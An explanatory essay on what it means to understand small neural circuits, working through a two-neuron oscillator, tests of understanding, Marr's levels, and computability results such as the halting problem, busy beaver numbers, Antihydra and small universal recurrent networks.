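# Whether people can fully understand small neural circuits

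## What it means to understand a small circuit

A neural circuit is a set of connected neurons, living or artificial, that together produce some behaviour, such as a leech's heartbeat or a computer model's guess at whether a photograph shows a cat. Some circuits have billions of neurons, and nobody claims to follow those part by part, but others have a hundred or fewer. Neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about whether people can fully understand a circuit that small, or a learning algorithm that fits in a few lines of code.

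The hopeful view starts from the number of parts. With so few of them, patient study ought to get to the bottom of the thing eventually. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay in a neuroscience magazine, calls models of two or three neurons highly interpretable and suggests that they may be all neuroscience needs. For circuits that evolved there is a further reason for hope. *Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits* relays a textbook's claim that evolution, though it tinkers at random, keeps arriving at the same limited set of circuit elements. (The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues along related lines from the fact that such circuits do something useful.)

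Some people doubt that small circuits can be fully understood, because the behaviour of a system with few parts can still be complicated. Computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do, has examples of very short programs that behave in very complex ways. In biology, Scientific American's *How to Map the Circuits That Define Us* (2017) says that no network is too small to frustrate attempts to understand it. It cites a crab stomach circuit of 30 neurons that still puzzles researchers decades after they mapped its wiring.

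People on the two sides of this debate often mean different things by "understand", and a circuit of two neurons is enough to show the difference.

### Neurons, connections and parameters

A living neuron is a cell with a voltage across its membrane. Currents through channels in the membrane raise or lower the voltage, and when it gets high enough the neuron fires brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neurons connect at synapses, where one neuron's activity raises the other's voltage (excitation) or lowers it (inhibition). An artificial neuron is a calculation that multiplies each incoming number by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero.

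A parameter is an adjustable number in a network. Weights are parameters, and living circuits have many others, such as the voltage at which a neuron starts to affect its neighbours.

If signals only run forward, from input to output, the output depends only on the present input. In a recurrent network, even one with just two neurons, the neurons feed back into one another, so the network's state depends on earlier inputs, and its activity can keep changing while the input stays constant.

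### Two neurons that alternate

Suppose two neurons inhibit each other and receive the same constant drive. They alternate indefinitely, one active while the other is silent. Biologists call this circuit a half-centre oscillator. Marder and colleagues (2005) describe how pairs of mutually inhibiting neurons form the core of the circuit that times the leech's heartbeat.

It is tempting to say that the neurons alternate because they inhibit each other, and leave it there. That can't be the whole story. With inhibition alone, whichever neuron got ahead could hold the other silent for good. Something slower has to undo its advantage. The simplest candidate is a brake that each neuron's own activity builds up. For neuron 1:

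τ · dx₁/dt = c − x₁ − w·y₂ − b·a₁

T · da₁/dt = y₁ − a₁

Here x₁ is the neuron's internal level, y₁ is its output (x₁ when positive, otherwise zero), a₁ is the brake and c is the constant drive. The inhibition has strength w and the brake has strength b. The level changes on a timescale τ and the brake on a longer timescale T. Neuron 2 has the same two equations with the subscripts 1 and 2 swapped.

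Now ask whether the pair could ever come to rest. Suppose neuron 1 stayed on permanently with neuron 2 silent. Its brake would level off at a₁ = y₁, which makes its output c/(1 + b), and the net drive to neuron 2 would be c − wc/(1 + b). If w is less than 1 + b, that drive is positive, so neuron 2 cannot stay silent. Suppose instead that both neurons stayed on at the same level. Any small difference between them grows if w is greater than 1 + τ/T, because mutual inhibition then amplifies the difference faster than the brakes can cancel it. So the pair has nowhere to settle, and alternates, when

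1 + τ/T < w < 1 + b.

When T = 10τ, the inhibition w = 2 and the brake b = 3, the two neurons alternate. With a weaker brake of b = 0.5, one neuron stays on forever. With b = 3 but weaker inhibition of w = 1, both neurons settle at the same steady level.

This explanation describes a mechanism, meaning how a circuit's parts and connections produce its behaviour. It identifies the slow process that the wiring diagram leaves out, shows why neither resting arrangement lasts, and applies to settings that nobody has tried. A circuit's function is separate from its mechanism. Function is what the circuit does for the system it belongs to, stated as a relation between inputs and outputs. This circuit's function is to turn steady drive into alternating activity.

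Two circuits can perform the same function through different mechanisms. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, Morozova and colleagues built half-centre oscillators out of real neurons from the crab stomach that are silent when isolated. A computer continuously measured each cell's voltage and injected the current that an inhibitory synapse from the other cell would have supplied. The team also injected an "H current", which switches on when a neuron's voltage falls and pushes it back up. With both currents, the cells began to burst in alternation.

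Which neuron triggers the swap depends on the threshold voltage above which a neuron inhibits its partner. If the threshold is low, the silenced neuron's voltage needs to rise only a little before that neuron shuts down the active one. This is called escape. If the threshold is high, the active neuron's voltage needs to fall only a little before that neuron stops inhibiting its partner, which is then free to fire. This is called release. Morozova and colleagues raised the threshold from −54 to −28 millivolts in 2-millivolt steps in 16 pairs of neurons, and the pairs shifted from escape to a mixture of the two mechanisms and then to release.

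Over a range of settings, the escape and release circuits had statistically indistinguishable rhythms, though each neuron's burst took up a smaller share of the cycle in escape circuits. The team concluded that nobody could in practice identify the mechanism from normal spiking alone. The two circuits respond differently when disturbed. A stronger H current speeds up an escape circuit, because the silenced neuron reaches its threshold sooner, but slows down a release circuit, because the active neuron stays active longer. Warming tends to disrupt release circuits and leaves escape circuits largely intact.

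### Five tests of understanding

The weakest test of understanding is whether someone can predict a circuit's behavior by simulating it. Anyone with the equations above can run them on a computer and predict the next swap without finding the inequality. Similarly, someone with a good enough simulation of every current in the crab neurons could correctly predict the effect of warming, yet might never form the idea of escape or release. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) gives an example from an old computer chip. A simulation built from the chip's complete wiring ran video games, but the standard analyses of neuroscience still produced no meaningful account of how the chip worked.

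A more practical test is whether one can repair the circuit or alter it in a chosen way. Jonas and Kording trace this idea to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Repair can be too easy a test, since replacing a dead neuron with an exact copy takes no insight, but altering the circuit is harder. Someone who knows the crab circuit's function and complete wiring, and wants a faster rhythm, cannot tell whether to raise or lower the H current, because the right answer reverses between escape and release. Knocking out parts to see what fails doesn't help much either. Silencing either neuron stops the alternation, which shows only that both are necessary. The Transmitter's essay describes a study of an artificial network with a single neuron between input and output, in which silencing one element at a time gave an inaccurate picture of how even that network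 worked.

Understanding a circuit also includes naming its function. The function of the half-centre oscillator is obvious from its output, so naming it is poor evidence that people can name the functions of other circuits, where this can be the hardest step.

A fourth test asks for the mechanism in a form shorter than the circuit itself. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, regard compactness as necessary for meaningful understanding, at least so far. Their example is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games and yet yields to a policy of three rules that never loses. For the board game Go nobody has found anything comparable. This test gets slippery for very small circuits, though. The two-neuron model has only five parameters, and an explanation of it in English is longer than the equations. What the inequality shortens is the catalogue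 of behaviours: it replaces a separate simulation for every combination of settings. (A later proposal, surprise accounting, measures this kind of saving in bits.)

The most demanding test is to know why every detail is there, such as why the threshold is −50 millivolts and not −35. In the crab experiments, it is −50 because the experimenters set it there. In an animal, the reason may lie in the species' evolutionary history, or there may be no reason at all, and no circuit could meet a standard that requires a reason for every accident.

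Full understanding, in the sense that makes the question worth asking, falls between these last two tests. It requires an account of the mechanism that leaves nothing important about the behaviour unexplained. For example, two accounts of the crab circuit might both explain why it alternates, but only one might also explain what happens on a hot day. That difference is important only if the crab ever gets hot.

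### Marr's levels

David Marr made the best-known attempt to put these distinctions in order. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) explains what led him to it. Physiologists had found single neurons that responded to specific things, including hands. Marr objected that describing what a cell responds to does not explain the cell, and that anyone who knew how such a cell worked should be able to program one. He made a similar criticism of his own early theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learned movement. Even if the theory was right, he wrote, knowing it would not enable anyone to program a mechanical arm.

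In 1976, Marr and Poggio set out four "nearly independent" levels of description in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. The version that became standard has three. The computational level describes what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out that procedure. For the two neurons, the computation might be to drive a pair of opposing muscles in turn. The algorithm is for activity in each neuron to suppress the other while a slow process reduces the active neuron's advantage. The implementation is membranes, synapses and H currents, or a few lines of code.

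Escape and release fit this scheme a little awkwardly. They differ in procedure, because a different neuron triggers the swap in each, but shifting a single voltage turns one into the other, and it took physical disturbances such as heat to reveal the difference. This supports an amendment by Marr's own collaborator. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) wrote that it was time to stress the connections between levels again, where *Vision* had stressed their independence. He also added two levels above the others, learning and evolution, which is where questions about why a detail is there would go. One colleague he consulted, Joel Leibo, asked whether evolution wasn't just another learning algorithm, and could not see how anybody would completely describe a system at either of the new levels.

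### What counts as small

A circuit of 100 neurons, each connected to all the others, has 9,900 connections. Giving each neuron its own threshold brings the total to 10,000 parameters. Even if each neuron can only be on or off, the circuit has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, far too many to list. Living neurons vary continuously and also have internal currents. The Transmitter's essay uses the number of connections as a rough measure of size, but acknowledges that this understates the size of living circuits for that reason.

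Counting neurons can also make a system seem larger than it is. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, describe a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose pattern of connections confines its activity to six dimensions. Six numbers can specify its state at any moment, so it is arguably a smaller system than many with a hundred neurons. A learning algorithm can be small in another sense, the length of its code. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that training then gives the network millions of weights.

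An account that people can comprehend has to be more than correct. A computer could test a million combinations of w, b and τ/T and record which ones produce alternation. The table would be accurate and useful for looking up a case, but a person could read it at length without noticing that two inequalities generate every entry. Similarly, a computer proof that checks a vast number of cases can establish that a circuit never gets stuck without helping readers understand why. Comprehensibility also depends on the reader. Lillicrap and Kording allow that some superhuman intelligence might understand a trained network that people never will.

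### The dispute over the word

Florian Engert, a Harvard neuroscientist who maps the brains of zebrafish larvae, told Scientific American that he tries to avoid the term "understanding": "If you map it out, you haven't really understood anything." Lillicrap and Kording make a similar point about artificial networks. They have every weight and can inspect any step of the computation, but they know of nobody who feels they understand how the trained network works.

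*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) argues that calling these networks mysterious is a mistake, and at worst a sales technique. It argues that engineers designed the networks, so they know the structure and what the networks are for, and that all computational systems, pendulums included, sometimes do things people cannot predict. It adds, fairly, that "understanding" is not a technical term in these debates. But someone can know a network's structure and purpose without knowing how it will behave, even if it has only two neurons. Whoever writes down the equations for the alternating pair knows its complete structure and what it is for, but doesn't yet know that it will jam if b drops to 0.5.

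## How complex very small programs can be

A little algebra showed what the two neurons would do. Computability theory studies even simpler systems, with no noise, hidden chemistry or measurement error, yet nobody has been able to work out what some of them will do.

### Turing machines

A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. The tape is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1 in the simplest version. At each step, the machine's head is over one cell and the machine is in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move one cell, and the state to enter next. An entry can also make the machine halt.

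Aaronson's survey of small machines, *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020), gives an example with two states, A and B. In state A, the machine writes a 1, moves right if the cell contained a 0 or left if it contained a 1, and enters state B. In state B, it halts if it reads a 1. If it reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves left and returns to state A. On a blank tape, with a 0 in every cell, this machine halts at its sixth step and leaves four 1s.

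A machine with n states has 2n entries in its table and 4n + 1 options for each entry, so there are 6,561 possible machines with two states and about 16.7 trillion with five. With a large enough table, a Turing machine can do any computation that a computer can, so the theorems about these machines hold for programs in general.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. No program can do this. The usual proof goes back to work that Alan Turing published in 1936, and it is short:

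1. Suppose there were a program H that took the text of any program, together with an input, and always answered correctly whether that program halts on that input.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text. If the answer is yes, D loops forever. If the answer is no, D halts.
3. Now run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have answered that it doesn't. If D loops forever, H must have answered that it halts. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

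The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A question about one particular program can't be undecidable in this sense, because either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct procedure for it, even if nobody knows which. The same is true of any finite list of programs, because a table could contain all the correct answers.

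In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much broader theorem about a program's function, meaning the relation between its inputs and its outputs. If a property of that relation, such as giving the answer 0 for every input, holds for some programs but not others, then no procedure can tell for every program whether it holds.

To see why, suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program has the property. Suppose a program that never produces any output lacks the property, while some program q has it. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, we could write a new program that runs p on x, throws away the result, and then does what q does. The new program has the property if p halts on x and lacks it if p doesn't, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

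Naming a program's function is one of the tests of understanding it, and Rice's theorem means that no general method can do this for every program. Programmers still routinely work out the functions of particular programs. The theorem also doesn't cover questions about a limited number of steps, such as whether a program stops within a million steps, because anyone can answer those by running the program.

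### Busy beavers

Both theorems cover programs of every length, so they leave open how short a program can be and still be hard to analyze. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that gives a way to find out. The goal is to find which n-state machine runs longest on a blank tape, counting only machines that eventually halt. The number of steps it takes is S(n), the nth busy beaver number.

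No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, it could also be used to determine whether any given n-state machine halts on a blank tape, because a machine still running after S(n) steps will never halt. S(n) also eventually exceeds every function that a program can compute.

The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. Experts have a poor record of predicting which values people would find, according to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025). Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady published a proof of it twenty years later, then predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. He suspected that some five-state machines would be as hard as Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. He expected patterns "beyond our powers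 of recognition", as quoted in the blog post *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870*.

The five-state busy beaver value was still unknown when Steven Byrnes cited it in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). Byrnes argued that brains probably do some useful things in ways that are inscrutable for all practical purposes. The busy beaver was one of Byrnes's reasons for expecting this, because no one knew whether some really simple programs ran forever. Byrnes added that this isn't quite the same as saying that people will never understand those programs. According to Aaronson, 25 five-state machines were unresolved at the time, and by 2024 all of them had been resolved.

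### The proof for five states

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The hard part was showing that every other five-state machine either halts by then or never halts. In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, to prove this. Most of the contributors had no academic affiliation. In the spring of 2024 one of them, known only as mxdys, released a complete proof.

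Many of the 16.7 trillion tables differ only in the names of their states or in entries that are never used. To avoid these duplicates, the proof starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry. It then makes one new machine for each way of filling in that entry, and repeats the process with each. This leaves 181,385,789 machines to classify, of which 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 run forever.

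To classify the machines, the team wrote programs called deciders, each of which recognises certain kinds of behaviour and returns "unknown" for everything else. The simplest one runs a machine for a while and checks whether it halts or falls into a loop, including a loop that repeats the same pattern further and further along the tape. It classified 175,373,810 machines, or about 97 per cent.

For nearly all the others, the deciders used invariants. An invariant here is a set of configurations (each consisting of the tape's contents and the head's position and state) that includes the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. A machine with such a set can never halt. This argument doesn't require following the machine's run, much as the inequality for the two neurons doesn't require a simulation.

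No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so they needed individual proofs. One behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop about 8.5 billion steps long. Another runs two counters in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence and would halt only if they fell out of step, which they never do. The last to be solved, Skelet #17, manipulates a list of numbers in a way related to Gray code, a counting system in which only one digit changes at a time. The formal proof that it never halts is almost 7,000 lines long.

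Brady had settled the last few four-state machines by reading printouts of their histories until he was satisfied that none would ever stop. For five states, the team used Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Coq checked that the enumeration omits no machine that matters, that the deciders never give a wrong answer, and that the thirteen individual proofs are sound. It also ran the enumeration and the deciders. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions.

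That makes the result about as certain as mathematics gets, but it doesn't mean anyone has understood each of the 181 million machines. Nobody has looked at most of them. There is little to understand about the looping machines, but people had to work out what each of the thirteen difficult ones was doing before they could prove anything.

### What the five-state champion does

The winning machine has ten entries in its table. "1RB" means write a 1, move right and enter state B.

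| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | halt | 0LA |

It is hard to see from the table what this machine will do. Following it by hand for the first 15 steps helps. By then the machine has written a solid block of six 1s, and it is back in state A on the blank cell just to the left of the block. It keeps returning to this arrangement with a longer block each time. Only the length of the block matters, so a rule on whole numbers describes the entire run:

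- a block of length 3k becomes a block of length 5k + 6;
- a block of length 3k + 1 becomes a block of length 5k + 9;
- from a block of length 3k + 2, the machine halts.

The blank tape counts as a block of length 0. Aaronson lists the lengths that follow: 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1584, 2646, 4416, 7366 and 12284. The machine halts at 12284 because that length equals 3 × 4094 + 2.

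The machine takes 5k² + 19k + 15 steps to process a block of length 3k, and 5k² + 25k + 27 steps for one of length 3k + 1. From a block of length 3k + 2, it halts after 6k + 12 steps. The step counts for the fifteen blocks add up to exactly 47,176,870. Almost two thirds of these steps are spent going from a block of length 7366 to one of length 12284, because the number of steps grows with the square of the length.

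Whether this amounts to understanding why the machine halts depends on what "why" means. By the standard of full understanding, the number rule does very well. It replaces 47 million steps with a calculation that fits on an index card, accounts for the exact length of the run, and predicts what the machine would do from a block of any other length. Shawn Ligocki pointed out on the mailing list *busy beaver discuss* in 2024 that many machines, including the two-state, four-symbol champion, simulate equivalent rules.

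The rule doesn't explain why the machine stops at 12284 in particular. As the lengths grow, their remainders on division by 3 look haphazard, so one would guess that a remainder of 2 must eventually turn up. If the remainders were random, a run this long would have a chance of about 1 in 200, and a search for the longest run among 181 million machines will turn up a fluke. Beyond that, the only explanation is the arithmetic itself, and an accident need not have a deeper one. The run from 0 also doesn't settle whether the machine would halt from every starting length. That question resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a similar rule, which asks whether you always get to 1 if you keep halving a number when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.

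### Six states and Antihydra

The longest known run of a six-state machine takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, which the collaboration keeps up to date. Here 10↑↑n means a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that nobody could physically write out such numbers in standard notation.

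Removing duplicates leaves about 33 billion six-state machines to classify. On 30 October 2026, 608 of them remained unsettled, or 1,303 if equivalent machines are counted separately. AI systems have helped to settle many of those settled recently. But finishing the list would mean settling a machine called Antihydra, which already looks out of reach. The bbchallenge collaboration identified this obstacle when it announced the five-state result in *BB(5) = 47,176,870*.

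As with the five-state champion, people have reduced Antihydra to a rule on numbers. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives the derivation and a Python version a few lines long. The rule starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. Each step adds 2 to the counter if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, then adds to the number half of itself, rounded down. The machine halts if the counter ever reaches −1. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and the counter goes 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11, 10. The machine halts only if at some point there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

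Almost certainly that never happens. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so the counter moves up 2 or down 1 as if on the toss of a coin, and on average it climbs by half a unit each time. Let P(n) be the chance that such a random walk ever gets from n down to −1. Since the next move goes to n − 1 or n + 2 with equal probability,

P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2).

The solution that fits is P(n) = ((√5 − 1)/2)ⁿ⁺¹, or roughly 0.618 to the power n + 1. People have run the number rule for 2³⁸ rounds, and the counter was then above 2³⁷. From there, the chance of ever reaching −1 is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion. The researchers describe this kind of conclusion with the word "probviously", a blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious".

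Nobody has proved whether Antihydra halts. The numbers in its sequence can be found by multiplying a certain constant by higher and higher powers of 3/2, rounding each result down and adding 1. Whether the machine halts depends on which of these numbers are odd and which are even. Nobody knows how to show that such parities behave randomly, or even that they avoid a long enough run of odd numbers. Kurt Mahler's Z-number problem, a long-standing open question in number theory, involves the same kind of difficulty.

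People know Antihydra's mechanism completely, and they can predict its state after any number of rounds that a computer can get through. Reducing the machine to a number rule makes this far easier, because the original machine would need a number of steps with more than 90 billion digits to get as far as the rule has. People also have good reason to expect Antihydra to run forever, but they have no proof. Mathematicians would consider that a serious gap, since their main question about Antihydra is whether it halts, but it would count as solved by the standards people apply to a heartbeat circuit.

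Predictions about some hard machines are even less certain. BusyBeaverWiki lists a six-state machine with an estimated 3/5 chance of entering a loop and a 2/5 chance of halting. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when there is a proof that it won't. They end their discussion of the sixth busy beaver value by predicting, alluding to Radó and Brady, that nobody will ever prove it.

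### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Some programs can't be fully understood even with more mathematics than we have today. One way to write such a program is to make it search for something. For instance, a 25-state machine checks the even numbers greater than 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and halts only if it finds one. Proving that it never halts would prove Goldbach's conjecture.

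ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory, and nearly all of ordinary mathematics can rest on it. A machine can be built to list every proof from those axioms and halt if it reaches a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so ZFC can't prove that the machine runs forever. ZFC therefore can't prove the value of the busy beaver number for machines with the same number of states.

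*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit example, with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a record of 432 states in August 2025. The record fell four times in October 2026, and AI systems helped check the later machines. The smallest listed, by Vladimir Reshetnikov on 21 October 2026, has 215 states. Aaronson guesses that ZFC already fails to determine the Busy Beaver value for 20 states.

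People designed these machines and know exactly what they do, so it would be odd to call them incomprehensible. Yedidia and Aaronson wrote theirs in a programming language made for the purpose, then compiled it into a table of states. There is even a good explanation of why such a machine never halts, which is that the axioms of set theory don't contradict one another. Almost every mathematician believes this, but no one can prove it from those axioms alone.

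Byrnes's essay also cites machines of this kind with 1,919 states, an earlier record. Byrnes guesses that some programs run forever for reasons nobody could grasp, even with "a brain the size of Jupiter". The theorem gives this guess some support, because whatever sound axioms people adopt, some programs will run forever without those axioms being enough to prove it. But the known examples illustrate the guess poorly, because people designed every one of them around a reason for not halting.

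### Rule 110 and small universal machines

Another way to measure how much small programs can do is to ask how small a program can be and still be universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given a suitable input. The best-known example is Rule 110, which Wolfram describes in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). Unlike a Turing machine, it updates a whole row of black and white cells at once. Its entire program is that a cell is black at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all black.

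In the early 1970s, the simplest known universal cellular automaton comparable to Rule 110 needed 18 colours. By the late 1980s, researchers had found one with seven colours and 343 cases in its rule. Rule 110 has only two colours and eight cases. Its rows develop small structures that move and collide, and Matthew Cook, who worked with Wolfram, proved that suitable arrangements of these collisions can carry out any computation.

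Preparing the starting row takes a great deal of work, though. Cook's construction encodes the program in carefully chosen patterns that repeat forever in both directions. Small universal Turing machines need similar preparation. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods built one with 15 states and two symbols that accepts an ordinary finite input, but the input has to encode the program it simulates. They also found a machine with two states and four symbols that can simulate Rule 110 if its tape starts with the right endlessly repeating patterns on either side.

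Blanchard and colleagues have also classified how every machine the same size as that last one behaves on a blank tape. Deciders settled all 2,154,217 of them, with no need for individual proofs, and the longest run that ends takes 3,932,964 steps. Since the last machine can carry out any computation when given an elaborate tape, most of the complexity is in the input. Aaronson makes a similar point about simple universal problems in arithmetic. To get an unprovable statement out of one, you generally have to give it a complicated input, something like a program that lists all the theorems of set theory.

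Stephen Wolfram draws a bolder lesson, which he calls computational irreducibility, from systems like Rule 110. He argues that for many systems with simple rules, the only way to find out what the system will do is to run it or do an equal amount of work. If a system is irreducible, nobody will ever have a formula for its distant future. This limits prediction, but a person can still know why each step follows from the last. Irreducibility is also hard to establish for a particular system, because one that looks irregular may still have a shortcut. The five-state champion's 47-million-step run looks disordered until someone notices the blocks, and then fifteen numbers are enough to describe it.

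### Hard cases and typical cases

The theorems of Turing and Rice show that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt or how it will behave. A finite list of correct answers exists for programs of any given size, but no method can produce that list for every size. Aaronson adds that any one sound set of axioms settles only finitely many busy beaver numbers, so finding more of them will keep requiring new ideas and eventually new axioms. Separately, mathematicians have not been able to determine whether one particular program, Antihydra, ever halts, even though its table has only twelve entries.

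It takes only one bad case to defeat a universal method, so a theorem that there is no such method is compatible with nearly every program being easy. For small machines on a blank tape, nearly every program is. The loop check alone dealt with 97 per cent of the five-state machines, and only 13 in 181 million needed individual treatment. With six states, the unsettled machines come to fewer than one in ten million. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2005 that, for one common type of Turing machine, there is a method that solves the halting problem for almost all machines, in the sense that the share it covers approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows. (In that type the tape has an end, and a random machine usually falls off it before doing anything interesting.)

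Most random programs are easy to understand because they do nothing of interest. This is only limited reassurance about neural circuits, because a circuit that runs a heartbeat or recognises a cat is not a random program. Antihydra isn't a typical random program either, since it came from a search that discards the easy machines.

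## Whether the results about programs apply to networks of neurons

The results about small programs concern Turing machines, and a neural circuit isn't one. Anyone who uses them to argue that small circuits can be incomprehensible needs a bridge from programs to networks, which usually goes like this:

1. Some very small programs behave in ways that nobody can work out.
2. A small network of neurons can run any program.
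3. Therefore a small network of neurons can behave in ways that nobody can work out, and nobody can fully understand it.

Machines such as Antihydra support the claim about programs. A small network can provably run any program, but the proof relies on an assumption about neurons that no physical circuit meets. The conclusion also assumes that predicting what a network will eventually do is the same as knowing how it works.

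### A network that can run any program

Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991) that a finite recurrent network can be universal, like Rule 110. Their network had fewer than 100,000 neurons. They reduced this to 1,058 in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), which they called a very conservative estimate, and later to 886. According to the review *Modeling the Mind* (2015), 870 of these are processors and 16 are input and output neurons.

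The neurons all update at the same time. Each passes its weighted total, plus a constant, through a function σ that turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, and leaves numbers in between unchanged.

The hard part is the unlimited tape. Siegelmann and Sontag cut it in two at the machine's head and treat each half as a stack, like a pile of plates, where only the top symbol is within reach. Moving the head means taking a symbol off one stack and putting one on the other. Each stack is stored in the level of a single neuron, as a number q between 0 and 1 written in base 4. A 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1, a 1 becomes the digit 3, and an empty stack is the number 0. Everything the network has to do to a stack is then simple arithmetic:

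- to add a 0, replace q with q/4 + 1/4;
- to add a 1, replace q with q/4 + 3/4;
- to read the top symbol s, compute s = σ(4q − 2);
- to remove the top symbol, replace q with 4q − 2s − 1.

For example, suppose a stack holds 1, 0, 1 from the top down. Its base-4 digits are 3, 1, 3, so q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. To read the top symbol, the network computes 4q − 2 = 1.4375, which σ cuts down to 1. Removing that symbol leaves 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, whose base-4 digits, 1 and 3, stand for the remaining symbols, 0 and 1.

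With the digits 1 and 3, a stack with a 0 on top is always between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with a 1 on top is at least 3/4, so σ can separate the two cases. Ordinary binary digits wouldn't work, because 0.0111…1 and 0.1 begin with different digits but can be as close together as you like.

The other neurons carry out the machine's table. They have to apply an operation only when the table specifies it, which could be done by multiplying by a signal c that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Siegelmann and Sontag used inhibition instead: σ(q + c − 1) equals q when c is 1, and 0 when c is 0. Jordan Pollack, who had designed an earlier universal network, had conjectured that neurons would need to multiply their inputs.

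These networks can simulate every Turing machine, so the halting problem applies to them too. No procedure can tell, for every such network, whether a given neuron ever reaches 0 or whether the network ever comes to rest from a given starting state. A little algebra can still show whether some networks come to rest, as it did for the alternating pair of neurons.

Other researchers have made universal networks much smaller. *Turing Computation with Recurrent Artificial Neural Networks* (2015) describes one with 259 neurons. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes one with only 11, in which some connections multiply neurons' levels together.

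But people can understand these networks very well. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) presents software that takes a Turing machine's table and calculates the weights of a network that imitates the machine, without any training. One example checks whether the brackets in a string match. Bates points out that every weight has a known purpose because of how the software builds the network. That would be true even of a network that ran Antihydra. Understanding a network from its weights alone would be much harder, and that is the usual situation with a living or trained network.

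### Precision and noise

Siegelmann and Sontag's network needs neurons with unlimited precision. To run the five-state busy beaver, for instance, it would at one point have to store a block of 12,284 ones in a single neuron. The neuron's level would have to be accurate to about 7,400 decimal places to get the block's length right. A standard 64-bit number can hold about 26 tape symbols. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) also objects that storing tapes inside neurons quickly runs into the limits of hardware.

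Noise makes the problem worse because removing a symbol multiplies both q and any error in q by 4. After the network removes ten symbols, an error of one millionth has grown to about 1, the neuron's entire range.

A cleverer design can't avoid this problem. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen studied networks in which noise shifts the neurons' levels at every step. If such a network's chance of being right has to exceed one half by some fixed margin, it can recognise only those sets of input sequences that can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. Given a mild condition on how smoothly the noise spreads, this holds however small the noise is, even with unlimited time and infinitely precise weights. It also holds for networks of spiking neurons. Conversely, for every set that a finite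 automaton can recognise, some recurrent network can recognise it without error as long as the noise stays below some limit.

A network with limited precision can still be universal if it can grow. The network in Chung and Siegelmann's *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* has 54 neurons of fixed precision, plus memory modules that add neurons whenever the tape needs more room. If the network can't grow, it can only imitate a machine with limited memory. Hobbs and Siegelmann (2015) built such a network from 52 neurons in *Implementation of universal computation via small recurrent finite precision neural networks*.

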